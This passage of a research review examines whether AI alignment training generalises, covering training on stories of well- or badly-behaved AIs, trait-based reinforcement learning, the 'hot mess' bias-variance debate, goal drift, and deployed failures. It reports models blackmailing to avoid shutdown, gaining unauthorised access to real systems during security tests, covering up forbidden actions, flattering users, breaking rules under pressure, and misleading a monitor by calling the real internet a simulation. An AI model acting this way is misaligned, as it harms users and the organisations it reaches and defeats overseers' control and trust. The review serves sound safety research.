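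|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% stories of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random answers would give 50 percent, so figures of 45 and 51 percent are weak evidence that a model leans towards bad behaviour. The fall to 9 percent is much clearer. The fall on the textbook questions shows that the model had not simply memorized answers from the documents. But those questions had the same format and the same language model wrote them, so they did not test the model in a very different situation.

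The advantage remained after Tice and colleagues put all the models through the same fine-tuning and preference training, which included safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The stories lowered average scores on seven tests of skill by at most 4 points. Adding them only in the last tenth of the original training gave most of the benefit.

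Developers of large models would find such a late addition much easier to adopt, so Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tried one on a model about the size of o4-mini, during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and the later training. They trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, without any safety training.

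On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies scored in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On seven tests of conversation, including one for deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT use, the two copies that had read documents usually scored about the same. The copy that had read about good AIs was less willing to blackmail someone, but the one that had read about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. On agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks and has chances to cheat or secretly break rules, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

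Korbak and colleagues suggest that either kind of document may have helped by making AI misconduct more prominent to the model, so that later training could teach good conduct more efficiently. Tice and colleagues saw something similar. After safety training, the model they had trained on text about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

The three copies also had similar scores in graduate-level science and competitive programming. These scores are not evidence that skills survive later training better than values do, because the documents had not taught any new science or programming skills that could be lost. A fair comparison would need documents that taught an unfamiliar skill, followed by the same reasoning training.

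### Rewarding a model for its own conduct

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded good behaviour directly and had much more success (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). They defined 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model write difficult conversations in 12 fields. In one conversation, a warehouse director has an important visit in 50 minutes and wants brighter lights on 620 robots, which would require new firmware. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for the sake of appearances.

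These conversations made up 5 percent of one model's reinforcement learning. A baseline model had the same amount of training, but only on ordinary data. On new conversations of the same type, the first model scored 60.7 and the baseline scored 40.6. Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 tests, independent of the training data, on subjects such as deception, scheming, cheating and health. The first model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, and its average gain was 9.1 points. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on 3.

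To see how far the effect could spread, they trained another model with only health conversations in the 5 percent. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 points higher. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, it scored 40.0 for honest behaviour, compared with 13.6 for the baseline. Conversely, a model whose conversations excluded health and science improved on tests of health advice.

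The improvement depended on what was rewarded. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the traits, the model improved on seven of ten representative tests. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, it did not improve significantly on any of the ten.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore also compared the models on 20 tests using only prompts that neither model refused. The average gain was still about 20 points on the seven tests of the trained traits. It was about 6 points on the other 13 tests, and on a test of scheming the scores were almost identical, at 54.9 and 55.1. So the effect of this training was also weaker on tests further from the trained traits,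 though it didn't disappear.

The training seems to have improved the model's skills too. It answered 76.2 percent of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 71.5 percent for the baseline, and solved 30.5 percent of realistic programming tasks, compared with 23.4 percent. This may be because honest, careful work leads to more correct answers. The error estimates reflect variation between test items but not between repeated training runs, so chance differences between the two runs could also explain some of these gains.

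Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to cause emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. On a general test of misalignment, the trait-trained model's score fell by 8 points, while the score of a model without the reinforcement learning fell by 36. Both models got much worse at answering health questions. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from this comparison whether the traits protected the model or whether any long period of reinforcement learning would have.

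### Teaching the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that training can fail to carry over even when it closely resembles the test. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. To try to correct this, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

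| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasoning (30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| More of the same (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final revision to fit Claude's constitution | 19% |

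Showing the reasons for the right action had a large effect, but repeatedly showing the action itself had little. The advice examples were the least similar to the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it, yet they matched the best result with a fraction of the data. Almost all of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers, so the topic alone was not enough (last row).

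The advice also helped on a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misconduct, but training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on cases like the test can therefore make the test less useful as a warning without removing much of the danger.

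Kutasov and colleagues think the original fault came from a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. In their view, a model that had to act by itself in a dramatic situation fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in similar stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. The researchers tried to change the model's expectations using documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

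Serious misconduct still occurs, though. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These incidents alone don't show which part of the training failed to carry over. Kutasov and colleagues concede that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they don't cover.

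### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new situation. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that learns to recognize forks. Recognizing a new fork of a familiar design is much easier than recognizing a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table. Tice and colleagues' textbook questions resemble the first case, and Korbak and colleagues' agentic tests are closer to the second. The two studies agree on questions close to the training data, so their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

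Training on health conversations reduced cheating in code, so distance can't be the whole explanation. The kind of data probably matters too. A model can learn from a story how a well-behaved AI might act without acting that way itself. Jagadeesh and colleagues instead rewarded the model's own answers, and Kutasov and colleagues trained on advice that showed the assistant reasoning about what to do. If the character explanation is right, both methods change the Assistant more directly than stories about other AIs do. Kutasov and colleagues also had success with stories, which complicates this, but many of their documents were about Claude by name.

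Later training matters too. Korbak and colleagues' model went through a long stage of reasoning training that had nothing to do with safety. In Kutasov and colleagues' test of persistence, the later training rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction as the documents. Jagadeesh and colleagues ran most of their tests straight after the training, so their good results might weaken after another large round of training in mathematics and code.

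The amount of text also differed. Tice and colleagues trained their models on about 5.5 billion tokens of stories, mostly during pretraining. That is roughly 16 times the 340 million tokens Korbak and colleagues used, which they say may have been too few or come too late. The studies also used different models, so they can't show how much each difference contributed.

Even if good and bad behaviour generalise equally well, good behaviour may be harder to achieve. Evans expects that training a misaligned model on a narrow set of ethical behaviours would also improve its behaviour in other situations. But almost any kind of misalignment is bad, whereas developers want a particular kind of good behaviour, which Anthropic's constitution describes at length. They also want it almost all the time. A model that programs correctly 99.9 percent of the time would be an excellent programmer, but if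 a billion people use a model each month and one in 1,000 encounters seriously misaligned behaviour, that is a million people a month.

This difference in standards can make values seem to carry over worse than skills even when they don't. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average gain of 9.1 points on outside tests, a little under half the gain on conversations like those in training. Many developers would be pleased if a new skill carried over that well, but it would not satisfy a developer who needs a model never to deceive its users.

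### Whether good conduct is one trait or many

If a single underlying trait produced all good conduct, training one kind of good conduct should improve the rest, and one test would predict the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for such a trait in 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. They scored the models on 33 alignment tests and calculated the correlation between the rankings from each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the models identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

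The average correlation was 0.107. This is weak, but when Jagadeesh and colleagues shuffled the scores at random, they nearly always got an average between −0.019 and 0.029, so the tests do have something in common. They also calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between the models. It accounted for 28.2 percent of the variation, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 percent for shuffled scores.

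A simple case shows how far this is from a single trait. If every pair among 33 tests had the same correlation r, the first component would account for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + 32 × r) ÷ 33

A correlation of 0.107 gives 13 percent, and a correlation of 0.7 would give 71 percent. The real figure is higher than 13 percent partly because some tests form clusters and partly because chance patterns are large with only 13 models. For example, two tests of whether a model admits it lacks information agreed closely. Two tests of reward hacking did not, even though both are meant to measure the same fault.

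Scores on the alignment tests correlate partly because they all depend on skill, since a model that knows more will also make fewer false statements. Jagadeesh and colleagues combined scores in science, mathematics and programming into one measure of capability and removed its influence. The average correlation between alignment tests fell to 0.063, while the first component's share hardly changed, at 28.8 percent. They could still predict a model's score on one test from its scores on the others, though the average correlation between predicted and actual scores fell from 0.288 to 0.165.

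Capability tests would probably correlate more strongly, since larger, newer models tend to be better at science, mathematics and programming alike. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not report how closely their three measures of capability agree, so their data does not establish the size of the contrast. The contrast would also be easy to misread, because the 13 models, from the tiny GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.5, differ enormously in skill, but the same company trained them all towards much the same standards of conduct. Correlations shrink when the things being compared vary little. For example, height predicts weight fairly well among adults in general, but hardly at all among people whose heights are within a centimetre of each other.

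If a model's capabilities were much more closely correlated with one another than its values were, a company that knew how well the model does in mathematics and science could make a reasonable guess about its programming. But knowing that the model doesn't flatter users would be little help in predicting whether it cheats on impossible tasks, so the company would have to test for that separately.

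## Consistent and inconsistent errors as models grow

Given the same conversation twice, the support assistant may close the ticket early the first time and repair the line the second. An assistant that pursued only closed tickets would presumably close it early both times. In an essay on what became known as the hot mess theory, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) distinguished an AI that narrowly pursues the wrong goal from one whose actions serve no consistent goal. People often behave inconsistently, and the theory holds that greater intelligence tends to make behaviour less consistent. If that is true of AI, the most capable systems might do harm mainly through blunders.

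### How much of an error repeats

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the intended result and the model's average result over many attempts at the same question. Variance measures how widely the attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

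error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose two models each get 30 percent of their answers wrong, with a right answer scoring 1 and a wrong one 0. The first model always fails the same 30 questions out of 100. Its average score on those questions is 0, so its bias there is 1 and its variance is 0. Over the whole test, its squared bias is 0.30, and its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. The second model answers every question correctly on 7 of 10 attempts. Its average score on each question is 0.7, so its squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. These also add up to 0.30, but the error-incoherence is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.7.

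The measure describes what a model's errors are made of and ignores how many there are. A model that gets every question right 99 percent of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99, although nearly all its answers agree. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure that counts successes too:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2 × success rate − 1)²

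This gives a score of 0.96 to the 99 percent model, 1 to the model that always fails the same questions, and 0.16 to the model that succeeds on 7 of 10 attempts. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. Their overall reliability score also covers robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures.

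### The experiments and their results

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The models answered graduate-level science questions, MMLU exam questions, and safety questions, such as how they would react to being disconnected. They also tried to fix bugs in real software. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question. When they checked this with 100 attempts, the averages for a whole test stabilized after around 30 attempts, but the figures for single questions may not have.

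For the exams, the researchers used a version of the split for the probabilities a model gives to each option. For software, they recorded which of a program's tests passed on each attempt. They also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Here bias means that the average endpoint of the networks' paths is away from the lowest point, and variance means that the endpoints are scattered.

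| Change | Effect on error-incoherence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions | Rises | Strong for exams, software and the small networks; mixed for safety questions |
| Larger model, easy questions | Falls | Fairly clear |
| Larger model, hardest questions | Stays level or rises | Noisy, and Llama 3 is an exception on MMLU |
| Larger network imitating the program | Rises | Clear, but only for one artificial task |
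| Larger reasoning budget | Falls slightly | No fall in Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging several answers | Falls | Expected from theory and confirmed in one model |

Difficulty could explain the result on length, since models reason longer on harder questions. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median for that question. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were considerably less consistent. The same was true of software tasks when they split the attempts by number of actions.

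The evidence from safety questions is weaker because the researchers left out the multiple-choice sets that showed no noticeable trend. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt when asked about being disconnected, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data.

Larger models made fewer errors overall. In the Qwen3 family, bias fell with size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest ones. Variance therefore made up a larger share of the remaining error as models grew.

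To study averaging, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and combined them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. For the model that succeeds on 7 of 10 attempts, averaging seven answers would reduce the variance from 0.21 to 0.03 and the error-incoherence from 0.7 to 0.25. An agent often can't use averaging, because it can't undo an action and try again. Averaging also can't correct an error that every attempt shares, such as when all seven copies of the support assistant would close the ticket. Asking another company's model may help less than hoped, since Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that larger models' errors are more alike, even across companies.

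### Consistent error is not the same as a wrong goal

Bias and variance can each come from a wrong goal or from missing skill. A model that has learned a common misconception repeats it on every attempt, which produces bias even if nothing is wrong with its goal. A model can also pursue a wrong goal on some attempts and not on others, which produces variance.

| | Consistent error | Inconsistent error |
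|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | An agent trained on CoinRun runs past the coin to the end of the level, wherever the coin is | A model fine-tuned on bad advice gives a malicious answer on one attempt and a decent answer to the same question on the next |
| Missing skill | An assistant with a misprinted manual misdiagnoses every router that shows a red light | A model slips at a different step each time it attempts a long calculation |

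The measure can be misleading for malicious answers. Turner and colleagues' fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time. If they had done so at that rate on every question, the error-incoherence would have been 0.6, so most of the error would have counted as inconsistent even though the training had lastingly changed the models' behavior.

A system may also pursue one goal in different ways. An assistant whose goal is to close support tickets might flatter one customer and send another a long questionnaire. Open-ended safety questions have no single right answer, so Hägele and colleagues measured how much the answers varied in meaning. That method would count the flattery and the questionnaire as variation, although both serve the same goal.

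Error-incoherence therefore can't show whether a failure comes from a wrong goal or a missing skill. Distinguishing the two takes a separate test, such as checking how quickly fine-tuning corrects the behaviour.

### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

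They make an important exception for wrong goals that developers train into a model by mistake. Their tasks had clear right answers, so they believe the training objectives were essentially sound. To describe cases where they are not, they divide bias further:

bias = gap between the model and its training objective + gap between that objective and the intended one

Greater capability can shrink the first gap and the variance, but it doesn't correct the objective. Suppose a support assistant has gaps of 0.3 and 0.1 and a variance of 0.24. Its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16, its total error is 0.40 and its error-incoherence is 0.6. A much more capable assistant with the same flawed objective might have gaps of 0 and 0.1 and a variance of 0.001. Its total error is 0.011 and its error-incoherence is 0.09, so almost all of its remaining error comes consistently from the flawed objective. Hägele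 and colleagues worry about this outcome and conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals has become relatively more important.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that "incoherence" suggests far more than the experiments measured. By the study's measure, a superhuman AI with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely incoherent, but that would be no reason to expect it to be harmless. The same measure would rate a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gave the same answer to every question. A co-author of the study replied that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

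Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the study, apologized for and corrected sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. On this view, a capable model with high variance and low bias would be much better than one with low variance and high bias, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time.

Inconsistency has an advantage, since copies with different goals are less likely to work together towards a bad end. But inconsistent errors can also be harder to catch in testing. If an agent deletes a customer's records in one run out of 1,000, a test of 100 runs has about a 90 percent chance of missing the fault.

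They also disagree about the effect of size. RobertM says that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. Sohl-Dickstein replies that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three main comparisons, and that the third is mixed. But one of those two is the artificial imitation task, and the other is a survey in which some people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. Only the mixed comparison measured errors in language models, so the case that larger models fail less consistently is weak.

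RobertM also argues that the small networks had a high bias because they lacked ability, so their results reveal little about misaligned goals. Sohl-Dickstein replies that patterns in small systems often continue in large ones and predict the future better than thought experiments. That may be true of bias and variance, but it doesn't answer the objection, because each network had a single objective to imitate and the smaller ones couldn't follow the path for long. Bias could have fallen as the networks grew because they became more skilled or because they grasped the goal better.

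Another dispute concerns a model that behaves well during tests but pursues a different goal elsewhere. Sohl-Dickstein says the framework covers such a model because its failures would be consistent and so count as bias. But they would count as bias only if the test recorded them. As long as the model hides its goal, the test records only its ordinary mistakes, which may be highly inconsistent.

The finding on length has had less criticism. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but offers a different explanation. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look right, while a long one can do so for almost any of them. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models. This is plausible for multiple-choice exams, but it is less obvious how it would explain the results on software tasks, where a model doesn't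 choose from a list.

### Errors and drift over long tasks

Whether long tasks produce inconsistent errors also depends on how the tasks are scored. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent. If a single mistake counts as failing the whole task, the agent completes 37 percent of 100-step tasks but only 0.7 percent of 500-step tasks. Error-incoherence on the longer tasks is only 0.007 because nearly every attempt fails, even though each mistake is random.

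*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) reports a similar pattern in embodied tasks, where an agent acts through a body. As the tasks got longer, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93 percent to 41, 26 and then 7 percent. Results varied most between runs at the intermediate lengths. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) adds that an agent that is confused at one step tends to remain confused at the next, so its slips are not really independent. Attempts can therefore differ greatly from one another even if each is internally consistent.

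This matters for goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from an assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions set one goal, such as maximizing profit, and later news and emails encouraged the models to pursue a competing one, such as cutting emissions. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores (from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal greatly reduced the drift. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

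Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 simulated quarters in any model they tested except the older GPT-4o-mini. But when each model took over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already moved away from the assigned goal, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to that goal. Most of the others varied greatly from run to run, and some seemed to recognize the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. In a related test, several models bought the right shares with new money but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Most models recovered well in a second setting, a hospital emergency queue, so the effect depends on the task.

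In the share simulation, the differences between runs would count as variance. But an investor has only one portfolio, and if the agent mismanages it, the investor isn't helped by the fact that another copy would have managed it properly.

Drift can also have a clear direction. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule and a series of 12 tasks, with comments in the code that argued against the rule. When the rule put efficiency ahead of security and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often. By the ninth task it did so in all ten runs, so the error was all bias with zero variance, and the failure here became more consistent as the series got longer. The model drifted far less when the rule favoured security and the comments argued for efficiency.

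In this case the agent failed to follow instructions, though many people would prefer its choice. Someone who can edit the code could still exploit this behavior by inventing security concerns. In another experiment, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke a rule telling them to write passwords into the code, even when there were no comments against the rule. A second check found no sign that they had planned to break it, so Saebo and colleagues suspect that some of these violations were failures of capability.

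The most recent evidence comes from much longer tasks. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build three-dimensional browser games from scratch, which typically took hours and around 1,000 calls to the model. For three of the models, a language model judged whether sampled actions still served the task. It judged that 99.7 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions did, along with 100 percent of GPT-6 Astra's and 96.1 percent of Kimi K3's. On the largest tasks, Kimi K3 strayed most in the first quarter of the work. Most of its violations broke instructions about how to work, for example by starting to code when told only to plan.

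Even the best agent's games met less than two thirds of the functional requirements, so these agents kept to the goal far better than they achieved it. This is evidence that long tasks alone do not make current models lose track of their goal. But no one pressed the agents to adopt another goal, and the reviewer judged only whether their actions served the task, so an agent with a hidden aim that also required a finished game would have passed.

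## What failures in deployed systems show about likelihood

Researchers chose the tasks in the experiments described so far, so the results can't show how often each kind of failure happens in ordinary use. Reports of real failures seem a more direct source, but their number depends on more than the failure rate:

recorded failures = opportunities to fail × failure rate × share that someone notices and records

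Suppose the support assistant handles 100,000 tickets in a month. It fails to find the fix for 2,000 and closes 500 early, so its capability failures are four times as common as its value failures. Missed fixes are routine, so staff write up only 1 percent of them. Early closures make customers angry, so staff write up 10 percent. The records then show 20 capability failures and 50 value failures. If customers instead give up quietly and staff write up only 0.2 percent of early closures, the same behavior produces records of 20 capability failures and one value failure.

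### Unknown opportunities and uneven reporting

Public counts of AI failures often leave out how many chances the systems had to fail. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during security tests. Most came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the institute ran Mythos 5 ten times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, then Mythos 5 had the lower rate of unsanctioned actions.

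A comparison on a known number of tasks is more informative. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show whether either model fails more often in its values than in its capabilities, because the comparison covers only misaligned behaviour.

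Unusual failures also attract more attention than ordinary ones. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the problem as agents "getting things done in ways nobody asked for", rather than models getting things wrong. Companies don't open a security investigation every time a model fails to fix a bug, so even tens of thousands of incidents don't show that value failures are more common than capability failures.

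Developers also test for the two kinds of failure at different stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company tested each ChatGPT update on mathematics, programming and general usefulness before release. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used tests for invented facts and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. By 2026, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of a model. A fault that reached the public in 2025 might therefore have stayed inside the company a year later, which makes it hard to infer a trend from public cases.

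### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

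Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Two changes that each shift 20 percent of the weight to user approval are harmless separately, but together they give flattery the higher reward, so training will favour it.

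This was mainly a value-specification failure, and the measured signal was at fault. OpenAI's written objective was sound on this point, since its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. Before the full withdrawal, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Under Shah and colleagues' tuning test, such a quick correction suggests that the model already had the ability to behave better.

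The exact cause is less certain. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account a few days later, it called its conclusions an "early assessment" and said only that each change may have contributed. Some of the bad answers may also have involved a lack of skill. It takes judgement to distinguish a user who needs encouragement from one who is about to make a serious mistake, and a model that lacks it could encourage both without any tendency to flatter.

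The tests missed the problem partly because they measured user approval, which had also helped to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to pass. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, among other measures, and the users liked it. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. Milder sycophancy might have gone unnoticed, and earlier updates may have contained some.

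It is also unclear how to count this failure. One faulty update affected conversations all over the world for several days, so it could count as one incident or as a vast number of bad answers. Weak arithmetic would also affect every conversation that needed arithmetic, but it would probably be recorded in a table of test scores rather than a list of incidents.

### Claude models that misjudged their surroundings

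Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during security tests. The models' task was to find hidden information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open.

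Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to regard the real targets as part of the simulation. It revised this in a September 2026 assessment that added a fourth incident. It now thinks the models showed biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were doing) and recklessness (a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). It also regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

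In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. To test whether it could tell the difference, the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. The model could interpret the evidence but did not do so in context.

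The researchers also altered the evidence at points in the original record and reran the model from there. In one test, they made the signs of reality clearer just as the model was about to commit to a harmful plan. It then said the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it acted against the target just as often, in about 45 percent. When they added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

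A model that stops when it learns the truth resembles Christiano's assistant that buys apples by mistake. But strong hints changed what Mythos 5 said without changing what it did, so a false belief can't be the whole explanation. When a reminder to stay within the limits of the task came immediately before the model's next action, it stopped at once in 90 percent of runs, but when the reminder came three turns earlier, it did so in only 40 percent. The model may have given the limits too little weight, or it may have been bad at keeping track of them while working.

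The other models made different mistakes.

| Model | Its stated judgement | Effect of correction or new evidence | Closest classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The setting is simulated | Stopped its original plan after an unambiguous statement, but not after strong hints | Wrong goal, mixed with a mistaken belief |
| Opus 4.7 | The company is real, but the exercise permits access | Usually held back after a notice that access was forbidden | Wrong goal, made worse by vague instructions |
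| Internal research model | The internet is a complete replica | Stopped when it realized its mistake, but continued in most reruns | Uncertain |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The targets belong to the exercise | Researchers have not yet tested this | Uncertain |

When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 about permission, it said in 75 percent of cases that it was authorized. When they then asked who had authorized it, it always conceded that nobody had. It could evidently work this out, but in reruns it raised the question in its own reasoning only 1.5 percent of the time. However, the people who wrote the instructions never stated which systems the models could enter, an important omission. After making its task impossible, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon it, but a fault in the test software prevented the model from stopping.

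Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training, but it found one decision that probably contributed. An earlier version of Mythos 5 had trained on some tasks that were impossible within the rules, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the final version because it feared they made the model lazy, and it also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the result much more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks about respecting limits had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model (1 is best). Anthropic now calls leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake.

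At least three things went wrong: people misconfigured the network, the instructions left out the limits, and the models judged badly. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Someone who had to assign each incident a single cause could choose human error, faulty instructions or model values.

The incident rate also depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. The company found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one run in 23,500. It later scanned 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training and found only the four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. Neither rate measures the risk for a model that is stuck on a task, has access to real systems and doesn't know its limits.

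Simulated versions of the tests come closer to measuring that risk. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. But the program running the simulation was set up to provoke misconduct, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in use. If they arose in one task in a million, even the 82 percent rate would mean an average of less than one such failure per million tasks.

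Some value failures may also mislead the systems that look for them. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads records of other models' work, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written claims that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. A miscalculation doesn't usually come with an argument that it doesn't matter, so counts that rely on such monitors may miss more value failures than capability failures.

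### A more capable model held back

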